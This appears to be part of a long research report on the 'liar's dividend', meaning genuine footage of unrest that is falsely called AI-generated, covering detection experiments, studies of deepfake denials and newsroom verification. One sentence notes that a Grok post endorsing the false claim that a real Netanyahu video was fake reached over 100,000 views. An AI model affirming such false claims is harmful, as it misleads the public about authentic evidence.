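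Even a popular correction could fail to reach the people who saw the false claim. If 600,000 people see the claim and 100,000 see the correction, at most one in six of those who saw the claim also see the correction, and there could be no overlap if the two posts circulate among different political groups. View counts also don't measure how many people believed the denial, which researchers have tested in experiments.

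People can keep calling a video fake after it has been verified, as a case outside civil unrest shows. In March 2026, accounts with ties to Iran claimed that a video address by the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, was AI-generated because he seemed to have six fingers. One post got more than two million views. Metodo Viral reports that fact-checkers quickly confirmed the video was real and that, two days after the address, Netanyahu held up both hands in a second video, filmed in a café. Sceptics then called the café video fake too. Some said it came from a photograph taken in 2024, although the café had opened only in the summer of 2025. More than 100,000 people saw a Grok post endorsing the accusation.

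### Cases that nobody can count

A false dismissal is recorded only after somebody proves that the footage was real. Suppose, again with invented figures, that people call 300 genuine clips of a crackdown fake, and investigators can authenticate 60 of them. The other 240 will look the same as clips that people rightly rejected, so a researcher who counts only confirmed cases will find a fifth of the true number.

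The authenticated clips are also unusual in that they tend to show a recognisable wall, street or cemetery, or a scene that several people filmed. After the January crackdown, people in Shiraz sent WITNESS photographs of blood on a pavement that showed only the ground, because raising the phone higher might have attracted the security forces. Without other evidence, nobody could match such a picture to a map, so a denial of it might never be refuted. Shahla, a woman in Tehran whose name Alimardani and Rigot changed for her safety, watched cleaners wash blood from the streets of her neighbourhood and took no pictures.

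Every case in the table ended with proof, so the table makes corrections look quicker and more dependable than they are. A large share of its cases also come from Iran. Denials may really be more common there, given the frequent shutdowns and the use of images as propaganda, but Alimardani, who has studied Iran's information controls for over a decade, documented several of these cases personally. A place without such a specialist could have as many false dismissals but far fewer documented ones.

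Some disputes stay open because the clue is too weak to settle them. Iran International describes viewers who doubted a video of a pro-government rally because the trees looked too green for a Tehran winter. A phone's colour filter, old footage or an AI generator could explain the green equally well. Viewers who never announce a verdict also go uncounted, like the one who replied to authentic footage of Iranian casualties that AI and manipulated headlines "made me question everything". Investigators have nothing to check when a denial names no image. President Macron, for example, complained of AI-generated pictures of the French riots without identifying any of them (Popular AI, 2026, *Macron's AI-fake claims and the crisis of video evidence*).

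## Does crying fake work? The liar's dividend tested

Supporters of Iran's government, Tanzania's health ministry and President Trump have all called real footage fake, but that is no proof that it helped them. Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron, the American law professors who coined the phrase "liar's dividend", argued in *Deep Fakes* (2019) that it can help. Their argument has four premises:

1. People know that convincing fakes exist.
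2. This knowledge makes them less sure of real footage.
3. When the person whom the footage incriminates calls it fake, they believe it even less.
4. The doubt lasts long enough to affect what they do.

If all four are true, guilty people can benefit from synthetic footage without making any. They could also benefit if only the last two were true, since politicians denied things long before AI existed. But that benefit would not depend on AI, so removing synthetic clips from social media would not reduce it.

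### What people believe about fakes

Most Americans had heard of deepfakes before the current video generators appeared. Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024), in *The Liar's Dividend*, asked Americans in two surveys whether they knew of algorithms that produce fake video. The share who did not fell from 22% in February 2021 to 8% in November 2022. The two surveys recruited people through different companies, so part of the fall may reflect who answered.

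The liar's dividend depends more on how common people think fakes are than on whether they have heard of them. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) expresses the dividend as the deniability of a genuine recording, meaning the probability a viewer assigns to its being fake. If viewers can't tell by looking and think that 5% of protest videos are synthetic, a genuine one is 5% deniable. If they think 40% are synthetic, it is 40% deniable, even if the true share is 5%. A general warning like President Macron's can therefore make genuine pictures easier to deny.

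### Suspicion or inability?

Sarfraz, Karim and Kim (2025), in *Synthetic Realities*, showed 87 people 36 short, silent clips, half of them real, and asked which were AI-generated. None of the viewers worked with AI, computer graphics or video. They called real clips real only 64% of the time, and real scenes of nature only 48% of the time. The researchers concluded that people have a general bias towards assuming that video is synthetic.

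The 64% figure does not support that conclusion by itself. Viewers who reject many real clips may be suspicious of everything, or they may be unable to tell real from synthetic. Psychologists separate these explanations with signal detection theory. It assumes that each clip produces some feeling of suspicion, usually stronger for synthetic clips, and that the viewer answers "fake" when the feeling passes a certain level. A bias changes that level, while a loss of ability means that real and synthetic clips produce the same feeling.

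In this invented example, a viewer judges 100 real clips and 100 synthetic ones:

| Viewer | Real clips called real | Synthetic clips called fake | "Fake" answers in total | Ability (d′) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 80 | 60 | 80 | 1.1 |
| More suspicious of everything | 60 | 80 | 120 | 1.1 |
| Unable to tell them apart | 60 | 40 | 80 | 0 |

d′ ("d prime") measures how well a viewer can tell synthetic clips from real ones. It equals z(H) − z(F), where H is the share of synthetic clips the viewer calls fake, F is the share of real clips the viewer calls fake, and z converts a share into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations. A viewer who is guessing scores zero. At the start, H is 0.60 and F is 0.20, so d′ is 0.25 − (−0.84), or about 1.1.

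The suspicious viewer and the viewer who can't tell real clips from synthetic ones both reject 40 real clips, twice as many as at the start. The suspicious viewer answers "fake" far more often than before, and so also catches more of the synthetic clips. The viewer who can't tell them apart answers "fake" as often as before but is wrong more often.

The viewers' errors in *Synthetic Realities* look more like weak ability than bias. Viewers recognised 79% of clips that AI had animated from a still image, 43% of those it had made from a written description, and 49% of real recordings that it had extended beyond the edges of the frame. The average across the three types was 57%, and viewers wrongly called 36% of real clips AI-generated. Half of the clips were real, so about 47% of all answers were "AI-generated", slightly below the true share of 50%. The result for nature scenes suggests that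 people may distrust some subjects more than others, but not video in general.

*Sure Enough to Share?* (Xue, Qian and colleagues, 2026), a much larger study, found similar results. It tested 973 American adults in November 2025. Each person watched 18 silent clips of everyday health, environmental and entertainment scenes, nine real and nine made with Sora 2, Veo 3 or Midjourney. Participants identified 62.5% of the clips correctly, including 63% of the real ones and 62% of the synthetic ones, with no significant bias towards calling clips real or synthetic.

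Shi, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *How do people watch AI-generated videos of physical scenes?*, tracked the eyes of 40 people watching five-second clips, half of them made with Google's Veo 3.1. When asked to identify the synthetic clips, the viewers were right 66.4% of the time, and 36 of the 40 did better than chance. The main text and a caption differ on which mistake was more common, but the difference is small in both versions. The table uses the main text's figures, and the d′ values for the two smaller studies are calculated from their averages.

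| Study | Viewers | Real clips called real | Synthetic clips recognised | "Synthetic" answers in total | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarfraz and colleagues | 87 | 64% | 57% | 47% | About 0.5 |
| Xue and colleagues | 973 | 63% | 62% | 49% | 0.66 |
| Shi and colleagues | 40 | 69% | 64% | 47% | About 0.8 |

Half of the clips in each study were synthetic, and viewers answered "synthetic" about half the time, as unbiased viewers would. They rejected about a third of the real footage because they could not reliably recognise it.

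Xue and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Davodi, Barrington, Farid and Cooper, *Perceptual Judgments of Video Authenticity*, as evidence that accuracy also varies with video length. In *Real or Synthetic?* (2026), 36 people had to choose between two alternatives on every trial, which leaves little room for a general bias. They reliably identified the synthetic content, but a person looking at one clip during a riot has no second clip to compare it with.

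### Does knowing about fakes cause the doubt?

These accuracy tests can't show whether knowing about fakes makes people doubt real footage, because everyone who took them had been told that some clips might be synthetic. Testing that requires a comparison group that wasn't told this.

In *Seeing Is Not Believing*, Wolf, Samaradivakara and colleagues (2026) split 100 people into two groups. One first watched AI-generated videos, clearly labelled as such, and the other first watched videos made by people. Both groups then watched videos made by people. Those who had seen the AI videos reported more doubt about whether the later ones were authentic and less confidence in their own judgements. This is direct evidence for Chesney and Citron's second premise, although doubts reported in an experiment may not be strong enough to make someone reject a video of a shooting.

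Shi and colleagues found a more subtle effect. Their participants first watched 20 clips and described each one in a sentence, then watched 20 others to decide which were synthetic. During the second task, their eyes made longer jumps across the synthetic clips and rested for less time on each place. One clip showed a balloon bursting. People who were just watching looked mostly at the burst, while those looking for AI spent more time on apparatus in which one stick turned into two. Someone checking a protest video for signs of AI may likewise notice a blurred hand but miss who fired a shot.

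There is also evidence against the premise that knowing about fakes makes people doubt real footage. In *Beyond Seeing Is Believing*, crowd workers made 960 judgements of 96 videos, some with a manipulated voice, picture or both. The workers knew that fakes existed, yet they rarely called an authentic video manipulated and missed many of the manipulations. The videos came from two standard deepfake collections rather than the latest generators, so people may judge a synthetic street scene differently.

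On balance, knowing about fakes probably makes people somewhat more doubtful, but their difficulty telling real from synthetic video looks like the bigger problem. It also helps a liar who calls real footage fake, because watching the video gives viewers little evidence against the denial. Suppose a viewer thinks that 40% of protest videos are synthetic and is as accurate as the average participant in Xue and colleagues' study. If that viewer judges a genuine video to be real, their estimate of the chance that it is synthetic should fall only from 40% to 29%.

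People who are bad at telling real clips from AI-generated ones often don't know it. The weakest quarter of Xue and colleagues' participants expected to be right 59% of the time but were right 45% of the time. The strongest quarter expected 64% and got 82%. Overconfident participants were more willing to share clips they thought were real and less willing to share those they thought were AI-generated. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that false dismissals could do damage without anyone posting a denial, because a viewer who is wrongly certain that a genuine video is synthetic may not share it.

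Training can help people recognise fakes without making them more suspicious of real material, at least for still images. Geissler, Robertson and Feuerriegel (2025), in *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment*, gave 1,200 Americans either no training or one of five short kinds, including written tips, a game and practice with feedback. The training improved recognition of fake images by up to 13 percentage points, and people trusted real images as much as before. Some earlier training had made people worse at recognising real images, a side effect that a campaign would miss if it counted only the fakes people catch.

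### What happens when a politician denies it

Schiff and colleagues were the first to test the dividend itself experimentally. Between February 2021 and November 2022 they ran five experiments with 15,287 American adults. Each participant read or watched a report of an offensive or embarrassing remark that one of four real politicians had made. The politicians were two Democrats and two Republicans, none of them in office or running for it. In two of the experiments, some participants watched a video of the remark, about ten seconds long, and others read a transcript.

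The researchers then randomly assigned the politician's response. In four experiments, some participants saw no response, while others saw an invented statement that called the story false and misleading, or called the video a deepfake. One version of the statement cited the general difficulty of knowing what is true, and another blamed the politician's opponents. Participants then said whether they would support, defend, vote for and donate to the politician.

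The table shows the gain in support compared with no response in the two experiments that included video. Gains are in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's answers varied.

| Experiment | Statement | Gain after a text report | Gain after a video |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2021, 2,503 people | Truth is hard to know | 0.19 | Not significant |
| February 2021 | Opponents are to blame | 0.15 | Not significant |
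| November 2022, 4,432 people | Truth is hard to know | 0.24 | Not significant |
| November 2022 | Opponents are to blame | 0.21 | 0.14 |

Crying fake worked against text reports. In the 2021 experiment, 44% of people who read about the remark and saw no response disagreed that they would support the politician, compared with 32% to 34% of those who also read a denial. Across all four experiments with a no-response group, the average gain in support was 0.17 for statements about uncertainty and 0.21 for statements that blamed opponents.

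Only one of four tests, in the November 2022 experiment, found that crying fake worked against video. That experiment repeated the 2021 one exactly. Schiff and colleagues suggest that people had become more aware of deepfakes, or that the midterm elections had just made them more partisan. The later participants also paid more attention; 96% of them passed both attention checks, compared with 44% in 2021, according to *Supporting Material for "The Liar's Dividend"*.

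Video should be harder to deny than text because people tend to trust what they see, and because it takes more to convince them that someone built a deepfake than that a reporter got a story wrong. False video also has more influence than false text. In *Deepfakes as a Democratic Threat*, Dan (2025) found with 2,085 participants that fake videos of a scandal seriously damaged an innocent politician's reputation but text-only fakes did not.

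A denial may raise support for a politician without making people doubt the story. In three of the experiments, denials had no significant effect on belief in the story, possibly because the question could be read in two ways. In the last experiment, participants were asked directly whether the politician "really said" the words. Of those who saw no response, 44% believed so, compared with 36% and 35% of those who read each of the two denials. Chesney and Citron's third premise therefore has good support only in this experiment, which used text rather than video. The denials didn't change trust in the media compared with silence.

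#### Fact-checks and plain denials

In one experiment, some participants read the denial and then a fact-check that rejected it, which removed the gain in support. This is encouraging, but the gain before the fact-check was only 0.08, less than half the gain in 2021, so there was little to remove. The fact-check also immediately reached everyone who had seen the denial, unlike a correction posted online days later.

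Another experiment, with 2,996 people and text reports only, compared blaming misinformation with apologizing and with a plain denial that did not mention misinformation. Blaming misinformation did better than apologizing by 0.10 standard deviations, but better than the plain denial by only 0.06, which could easily be chance. If a politician gains as much by saying "I never said that" as by blaming misinformation, the spread of misinformation may not be giving politicians any extra advantage. The result would also fit if plain denials themselves work better now that everyone knows about fakes, but the experiment could not test this.

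#### A test with newer video

All of these data are from before ordinary people could make realistic video from a written description. *Watch out for false claims of deepfakes and actual deepfakes*, a Brookings summary of the research, suggests that false claims of deepfakes may become more effective as awareness of deepfakes grows. Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026), in *Deepfake! A Liar’s Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, tested this with video in Germany in early 2024.

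The 182 participants watched a real recording of one of two American politicians, Dade Phelan or Robin Comey, slurring a speech. The researchers told them to imagine they had found it on social media with a claim that the speaker was drunk. The participants then read an invented statement in which the politician either apologised or called the video a deepfake.

Participants rated the politician's leadership on a scale from 1 to 7. Among people who had read the deepfake claim, Phelan scored 4.39 and Comey 4.07, compared with 2.97 and 3.01 among those who had read the apology. Participants also rated whether the video was technically manipulated, from 1 (it wasn't) through 4 (undecided) to 7 (it was). Phelan's video scored 5.21 and Comey's 4.12 after the deepfake claim, compared with 4.09 and 3.32 after the apology.

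This effect on video is large, but the comparison exaggerates the dividend. Apologising for being drunk confirms the worst reading of the recording, so the apology itself probably lowered the ratings. No group saw the video without a response, so we can't tell how much the deepfake claim raised them. The German participants were mostly students and had no stake in Texas or Connecticut politics. Few had seen the videos before, whereas half of the videos in Schiff and colleagues' experiments were somewhat familiar, which may have made those harder to deny.

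Only about a sixth of the difference in leadership ratings (0.20 of 1.22 points) came from people believing the video was manipulated. The rest may be because people prefer a politician who fights back, or because they marked down the one who admitted drinking.

The scores after the apology are more worrying. Phelan, the person on camera, had acknowledged that the video was real, yet in early 2024 people still rated it at 4.09, almost exactly "undecided" about whether it had been manipulated.

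### Politics or picture quality?

Sceptics can make a strong case that the liar's dividend is a new name for an old habit that doesn't depend on AI video. In 2017 Spain's foreign minister, Alfonso Dastis, responded to images of police violence in Catalonia by saying he had "seen fake photos that date back to 2012". Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, dismissed an Amnesty International report by saying "you can forge anything these days". On this view, people reject footage mainly because they dislike what it shows or who published it, and "it's AI" is just the latest excuse.

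Sudan, where the army has been at war with a paramilitary group, the Rapid Support Forces, since April 2023, is a good place to look for evidence of the liar's dividend. Mohamed (2025), in *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes*, analysed about 100 of the most-liked comments on each of two X posts, one about a genuine audio recording and the other about a synthetic one.

The genuine recording was a leaked conversation in which the politician Mubarak Ardol and two others expressed unpopular views about the 2018 revolution. In July 2023 Ardol announced that AI had produced it. Of 105 comments, 91.4% expressed distrust of his denial and 1.9% accepted it. Mohamed sorted the reasons for this distrust, and the most common, at 35.2%, was that AI could not have made the recording, which contained inside jokes, local slang and people talking over one another. Another 23.4% were calls for Ardol to take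 responsibility, and 16.4% expressed distrust of him.

In March 2024, the Israeli news presenter Jonny Gould shared the synthetic recording, which appeared to show the army chief, Abdel Fattah al-Burhan, planning an attack on civilians. Of 106 comments, 82.1% expressed distrust of the post and 9.4% expressed trust. Most commenters were right to distrust it, but only 10.3% of the reasons given mentioned AI, while 37% concerned Gould's reputation or motives. In another 16.4%, people accepted the recording and defended what the general had said in it.

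Mohamed concludes that political loyalty drives these judgements more than any skill in spotting AI. The reactions to Gould's post fit that conclusion well, but the reactions to Ardol fit it less well because the most common reason people gave was technical. In 2023 it was fair to tell Sudanese listeners that AI couldn't imitate three people interrupting each other. That argument is weaker now, so a politician who makes Ardol's excuse today has a better chance of being believed.

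The study's most striking example does involve video. Early in the war, army supporters spread a rumour that the commander of the Rapid Support Forces, Muhammad Hamdan Dagalo, known as Hemedti, was dead. They dismissed later videos of him as AI, a twin or even a robot. The Sudanese fact-checking organisation Beam Reports surveyed 378 people who had seen a video of him after the rumour began. Of these, 52.6% believed it was real, and the rest distrusted it or were unsure. Politics probably contributed to the doubt, since many Sudanese had reason to wish him dead, but the survey figures don't show how the loyalties of doubters and believers differed.

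The Sudan study can't establish that politics predicts disbelief better than picture quality does. The two recordings it analysed had no pictures, and Mohamed had to infer people's loyalties from comments already filtered by a feed sorted by likes.

Picture quality does affect credibility when the subject isn't political. *Is Seeing Believing?* (Wegmann, Stevnsborg and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2023 experiment in which 333 Americans watched a two-minute lecture about viruses. Some saw the original and others saw a version with a faint, drifting duplicate of the picture laid over it. Viewers found the distorted version less credible, although the words were the same. A second experiment with a milder distortion gave a similar result. Bystander footage of a riot is often dark, shaky and compressed by several apps, so some of it may lose credibility in the same way. But a drifting duplicate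 is an unusual distortion, and viewers may forgive ordinary phone blur more readily.

In the American text experiment of November 2022, 72% of people from the opposing party strongly disagreed that they would support the politician, compared with 12% of people from the politician's own party, a gap of 60 percentage points. The denials reduced the 72% to between 55% and 59%, a drop of 13 to 17 points. Party predicted people's attitudes far better than the denial did, as sceptics would expect.

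But partisanship alone does not explain the gain from denying. Across the four experiments with a no-response group, statements that blamed opponents raised support by 0.28 standard deviations in the politician's own party and by 0.17 in the other party. If denial merely gave loyal supporters an excuse, it should not have raised support among people who disliked the politician. The experiments used embarrassing remarks by politicians who had left office, so a dead protester's family may be less forgiving of a police denial.

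### How long the doubt has to last

Chesney and Citron's last premise has the least evidence. Schiff et al. and Grohmann et al. both measured support right after the denial, so neither group can say whether the gain lasted until the next day. Schiff et al. add that their results may overstate the effect in real life, where people see the scandal and the denial at different times and often more than once.

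The closest evidence on how long the effect lasts comes from fake videos, not denials of real ones. PsyPost's *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are* describes an experiment in which fake videos damaged politicians' reputations, but most of the damage faded within a week. If doubts about real footage fade at a similar rate, crying fake would do little for a politician who faces an election six months later.

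Even temporary doubt can matter in an emergency, though. In the six cases from Iran and Minneapolis where the timing is known, evidence that the footage was real became public between one day and about a week after the footage appeared. Three days of doubt could cover the whole period in which a foreign government decides whether to condemn a crackdown, or a family decides whether to join the next march. The sceptics' evidence that voters recover doesn't rule out this harm, because those decisions can't be made again.

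Gabon is an example of what can happen in the interval. Schiff and colleagues recount that a video showed the country's president in good health, and an allegation that it was a deepfake helped prompt a failed military coup. Soldiers who are ready to seize power presumably have other grievances, so the allegation may have been a pretext, but they could use it as one only while people were unsure about the video.

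A denial can also gain time even if it barely changes what anyone believes. Suppose an editor publishes protest footage only when it is at least 90% likely to be real, and judges one clip 92% likely to be real. The ministry then calls the clip fake. Because a ministry would probably deny the clip whether or not it was real, the denial might lower the editor's estimate only to 91.6%. On the evidence alone, the editor should still publish.

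Many newsrooms would still wait, because a ministry's denial turns an ordinary clip into a disputed one, and an editor who publishes a disputed clip has more to explain if it turns out to be fake. *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof before the International Criminal Court* (2026) describes the same effect in trials, where claiming that a video is fabricated can help the defence even if the judges reject the claim. If a newsroom holds every disputed clip until someone has confirmed the street and the date, and confirmation takes a day, the ministry can delay publication by a day with a one-sentence denial. The length of the delay depends on how long the clip takes to check, whatever readers think about deepfakes.

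## How footage is verified under time pressure

A newsroom that holds a clip for verification needs to find out who recorded it, where and when, and whether it shows what people claim. BBC journalists ask where and when someone filmed a clip and why they posted it, according to GoTranscript's *BBC Explains How It Verifies Viral News Videos*, a summary of the broadcaster's explainer.

Refuting a caption is usually quicker than confirming one. If a video is captioned as a riot in Paris, a metro sign from another country is enough to disprove the caption, but confirming it requires answering every open question about the footage. So when a ministry calls real footage fake, journalists have the slower job of confirming that it is real.

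### From the earliest copy to publication

Checking normally starts with a search for the earliest copy. A journalist takes still frames from the clip and runs a reverse image search, which looks for matching pictures. This takes roughly a few minutes, though newsrooms seldom publish how long each step takes. If a copy is older than the riot it supposedly shows, the clip must show something else. Finding no older copy proves much less, because the search engine may have missed the original or someone may have cropped or mirrored the picture. Journalists also make this step harder. An interviewee in Tow Center's *Amateur Footage*, an older study of how newsrooms use eyewitness video, complained that people work from whatever is trending and lose the context of the original post.

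The next step is to ask the person who posted the clip whether they filmed it. The same researchers studied messages that journalists sent to uploaders after breaking news, and found that the journalists asked for permission but rarely considered whether the footage was the original. More useful questions are where the person stood, what happened just before and after, and whether they have other pictures from around the same time. A real witness may answer within minutes, while someone who only copied the clip will struggle. The step fails if the uploader lies, never replies or would be endangered by replying.

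A cooperative witness can also send the original file, which may contain the time, the type of phone and sometimes the coordinates. Social platforms commonly strip these details from the copies they distribute. Reading them takes minutes, but they are only supporting evidence unless the camera signed them cryptographically. A phone's clock can be wrong, and free software can change the other details.

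Geolocation means finding where someone filmed by matching visible features to maps, satellite pictures or street-level photographs. It can take minutes if there is a readable sign, but a row of similar flats may take days. It can establish the place but not the date, and it depends on good maps. A team checking footage of Nigeria's 2024 protests against rising prices found that Google's maps lacked current detail even for the capital, Abuja. According to *Rewriting the Rules of Digital Verification*, an article from the Global Investigative Journalism Network, the team replaced Street View with residents' drive-through videos and satellite pictures with drone footage from YouTube. Smoke and police vehicles still hid many of the landmarks.

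Dating a clip can take minutes or hours. Weather records can rule out a date if the clip shows a wet street and the day was dry, and a burned shop can show that the clip was filmed after the fire. Shadows can also rule out a date. On flat ground, a person of height h casts a shadow of length h ÷ tan(e), where e is the angle of the sun above the horizon. At midday on 9 January the sun over Tehran reaches about 32°, so a person 1.8 metres tall casts a shadow of about 2.9 metres, the shortest of that day. If people in a clip cast shadows shorter than their own height, the clip can't be from Tehran on 9 January. But the sun takes almost the same path on 8 January, and again in early December, so matching shadows can't confirm the date.

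A second recording of the same moment can establish both when a clip was filmed and what happened. It has to come from a different person in a different position, and the best evidence is a detail that neither person was trying to film, such as the same bus passing at the same moment. Reuters used a livestream in this way to date the panic at Guadalajara's airport. Copies of one clip posted by many accounts count as one recording. A second angle may turn up within an hour in a city centre, but on a side street there may never be one.

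People on the spot can sometimes answer faster than any of these methods. A shopkeeper reached by phone can report whether the window across the road is broken. But residents may be frightened, partisan or repeating what they saw online, so verifiers should ask what they can see from where they are.

The last step is to publish with a stated degree of confidence. In *No hay pruebas de que hubiera individuos con fusiles de asalto AK-47*, a fact-check for the Spanish public broadcaster RTVE, Bayo Pérez and Hernaiz (2026) concluded that there was no proof that men carried assault rifles at the French protests of 17 October, and reported that the authorities denied it. "No proof" is more accurate than "false", since nobody could have inspected every street.

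Broadcasters often say only that they have not independently verified the footage. Journalists told the Tow Center that they disliked this wording, partly because it hides the checks they did make. A caption saying that the newsroom has confirmed the street but not the date is slightly longer but gives viewers much more information.

### The street vendors on Gran Vía

Four fact-checking teams published their work on the Madrid video, in which men sell football shirts and handbags on a pavement. False captions said the goods were luxury items looted in France.

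Maldita.es' *Cómo un vídeo del "top manta" en la Gran Vía de Madrid* (2026), an investigation by Spanish fact-checkers, traces the video to a post on X of 12 October. The person who posted it complained that illegal vendors were blocking the pavement between Gran Vía and Callao, and did not mention France. Lead Stories found the same post but dated it 11 October. Both dates are right because of the time difference. The number at the end of an X post's address encodes the time of posting, which in this case was 23:42 UTC on 11 October. That was still evening in the United States but 01:42 the next morning in Madrid. The protests turned into riots on 17 October, so the video is at least five days too old to show them.

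The location was easy to find. The video shows a bus with "Madrid" written on it and, thirteen seconds in, the name Gran Vía under the Madrid metro's red diamond logo. Lead Stories matched the station entrance to a daytime Street View picture, and Maldita.es identified the Telefónica building beside it.

The date and the place are both needed, because someone who knew only the place could argue that thieves had driven the goods from France to Spain. The date alone would not rule out earlier looting in France, where the student protests had begun in late September. Lead Stories searched for earlier reports of looting in Paris and found only results from the previous four days, but this is a weak check because news searches favour recent stories.

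None of the four teams reports contacting the person who posted the video or obtaining the original file, so it is still unclear who filmed the vendors and on which day. *This Video Doesn't Show Goods Looted by French Protesters Being Sold* (K, 2026), published by the Indian news site The Quint, links to a post from 6 October with similar pictures and a caption about street vendors in Madrid. If that post shows the same recording, the post of 12 October was itself a copy, which would only strengthen the case against the French caption. But if the video had been evidence of a police shooting, journalists would have needed to find the person who filmed it.

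Maldita.es counted about thirty posts in 13 languages that presented the video as French, with roughly 2.5 million views. The Russian state channel RT shared it, and some outlets added their own logos, which made a copy look like original reporting. The false version began to spread on 20 October, and an archived page shows that the Israeli channel i24news had published it by 17:17 UTC that day. Maldita.es published its investigation at 10:05 UTC the next morning, at least 16 hours and 48 minutes after the false claim appeared, even though the station's name is legible in the video.

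### Checks on the event and checks for glitches

Fact-checkers can look for glitches left by the generator, or compare the footage with other evidence about the same place and time. Full Fact's *Cost of living protest video is AI generated* used both methods on a synthetic clip from May 2026 that seemed to show a huge march in London. Flags in the background merge, and the file carries an invisible watermark. The fact-checkers also found that the streets in the aerial shot match nowhere in London, and that nobody else seemed to have filmed the march.

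Glitches are the clue most likely to disappear as generators improve. Suppose 40% of doubtful clips are synthetic, and 80% of the synthetic clips and 5% of the real ones contain an apparent glitch. A clip without one then has a 12% chance of being synthetic. If better generators cut the 80% to 20%, that chance rises to 36%, close to the original 40%, so the absence of glitches is very little evidence that a clip is real.

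Verifiers can compare independent recordings of the same event even when the picture quality is poor. Five recordings of one street make ten pairs, and in every pair the same people, vehicles and sounds have to appear in the right positions at the right moments. Real recordings match because they show the same event. A forger has to fabricate all of those matches and post the clips from accounts that seem unrelated, and still can't control what other people on the street recorded.

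The main objection to geolocation is that generators can now set an invented event in a real place. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) describes video models that produce extended scenes in which voice, movement and camera develop together, and models that generate interactive three-dimensional worlds. Altered still images can already defeat a simple comparison with a map. The picture of Carlisle Bridge apparently showed the real bridge, and the wolf in Daejeon stood in a real street, so geolocation would have confirmed both places.

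During the French unrest, images of someone dressed as the Pink Panther among protesters and riot police spread on X, together with a synthetic video. Lead Stories traced several of the stills to real photographs from Armenia in 2015, Athens in 2010 and the Champs-Élysées in May 2025. The Champs-Élysées image would have passed a location check, but a reverse image search exposed it by finding the original, which shows police carrying a person in black.

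The objection is therefore right about geolocation used alone. A match to a real street no longer shows that the event happened there, although a mismatch still refutes the caption. The objection is much weaker against checks that use sources outside the forger's control, such as the engineers' inspection in Lancaster, the cameras around the zoo in Daejeon and the webcams in Paris. However, these cases would not include fakes that passed every check.

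A forger might generate several consistent views of one real street. Investigators would then have to look for traces the event should have left, such as broken glass the next morning or injured people, and for bystanders' recordings that show nothing unusual. This would work in a busy square, but in an empty side street even a genuine clip may be the only recording.

### Newsroom teams and local verifiers

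The BBC assigned about 60 journalists to BBC Verify when it launched the unit in 2023, according to BBC's *Explaining the 'how'*. If each worked 37.5 hours a week and shifts were spread evenly around the clock, about 13 would be on duty at any moment, before allowing for holidays and sick leave. Only some of them would be checking video, because the unit also analyses data and checks politicians' statements.

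The BBC's *Fourteen days inside BBC Verify*, a visitor's account of the team, describes slow and deliberate work. One journalist compared a viral clip of a missile hitting an American fighter jet and a warship, frame by frame, with footage from a video game. The clip was fake, and millions of people had already seen it.

The BBC also began publishing the team's checks in a live blog in June 2025. By May 2026 it had paused the blog and did not plan to restart it, according to The Spectator's *BBC Verify's greatest hits* (2026), which cites a report in the Times. The magazine, which is hostile to BBC Verify, also accuses it of wrongly describing an incident in Hull during the riots that followed the Southport stabbings, so a specialist team can still make mistakes in a fast-moving riot.

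A team of this size has to choose what to check. Shayan Sardarizadeh, a senior journalist at BBC Verify, would rather spend the team's time on a video with 5 or 10 million views than on one with 2,000, according to GIJN's *How BBC Experts Confirmed Hundreds Killed in Iran’s Protest Crackdown* (2026). During the deadly protests of September 2025, fact-checkers in Nepal instead chose claims that could inflame tensions or trigger violence, according to Poynter's *In the absence of truth misinformation becomes harmful*. These included a recycled video presented as an attack on the Pashupatinath Temple.

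The Nepali rule suits unrest better, because a clip with 2,000 views can be dangerous if all the viewers live on one street. It is harder to apply, because someone has to predict which rumour will cause violence. Neither rule helps a witness whose genuine recording of a shooting has a small audience and seems unlikely to start a riot.

In many countries people have no team to verify footage for them. On 20 October 2020 Nigerian soldiers and police fired on protesters at the Lekki Toll Gate in Lagos. Protesters filmed the attack, and the army denied the reports on Twitter. WITNESS's *Why Do We Need Community-based Approaches to Visual Verification?* (2025) argues that too few local people had the expertise to authenticate the recordings. Amnesty International built a timeline, which CNN corroborated with protesters' footage. WITNESS credits this international pressure with the judicial inquiries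 that followed.

WITNESS's *Community-based Approaches to Verification* sets out steps and tools that residents, activists and local journalists can use to verify footage where official sources may be missing or untrustworthy. It relies on local knowledge that maps lack, since residents may recognise a hand-painted shop sign, a dialect in the background or the way disputes at a particular market usually end. In 2024 WITNESS also brought 17 media practitioners from five West and Central African countries to Abuja to develop the method. During Ghana's elections that year, it put local journalists in touch with its Deepfakes Rapid Response Force, which gives them access to forensic specialists.

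Local knowledge is most persuasive when it leads to something that outsiders can check. A government can dismiss a resident who says "that is my street" as partisan. But if the resident drives down the street with a camera, as people in Abuja did, anyone can compare the two videos. It isn't clear how quickly such networks work during a crisis, because the Nigerian team was building an archive for later investigations.

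### Measured times

The most systematic timings come from Community Notes, X's system in which users write corrections to posts and vote on which ones to display. *Fact-Checking Comments Precede Community Notes to Misleading Posts on X* (2025) covers 1,841 misleading posts and more than 2.2 million comments on them. *The Synthetic Media Shift* (2026) compares misleading posts that contain AI-generated images or video with other misleading posts, and *Beyond the Crowd* (2025) covers about 30,000 notes on health claims. None of the three studies focuses on crises, so the table adds two cases from periods of unrest.

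| What people measured | Time from the post or claim | Source |
|---|---|---|
| First comment correcting a misleading post | About 6 minutes (median) | *Fact-Checking Comments Precede Community Notes to Misleading Posts on X* |
| First note on the same posts | 9.7 hours (median) | *Fact-Checking Comments Precede Community Notes to Misleading Posts on X* |
| First note on misleading AI-generated video | 11.3 hours (median), against 9.1 for other video | *The Synthetic Media Shift* |
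| First note on a health post | 10.4 hours (median), then 7.2 more for a verdict | *Beyond the Crowd* |
| Fact-check of the Nepali temple video | "Within a few hours" | Poynter |
| Fact-check of the Madrid video | At least 16 hours 48 minutes | Maldita.es |

Correct objections appear almost at once, as the six-minute figure shows, but the study includes only posts that were misleading. It can't measure how often early commenters wrongly dispute genuine footage, as people did with the Pretti video and the graves at Minab. An editor who treated the first sceptical reply as a warning would catch fakes sooner but would probably also dismiss more real recordings.

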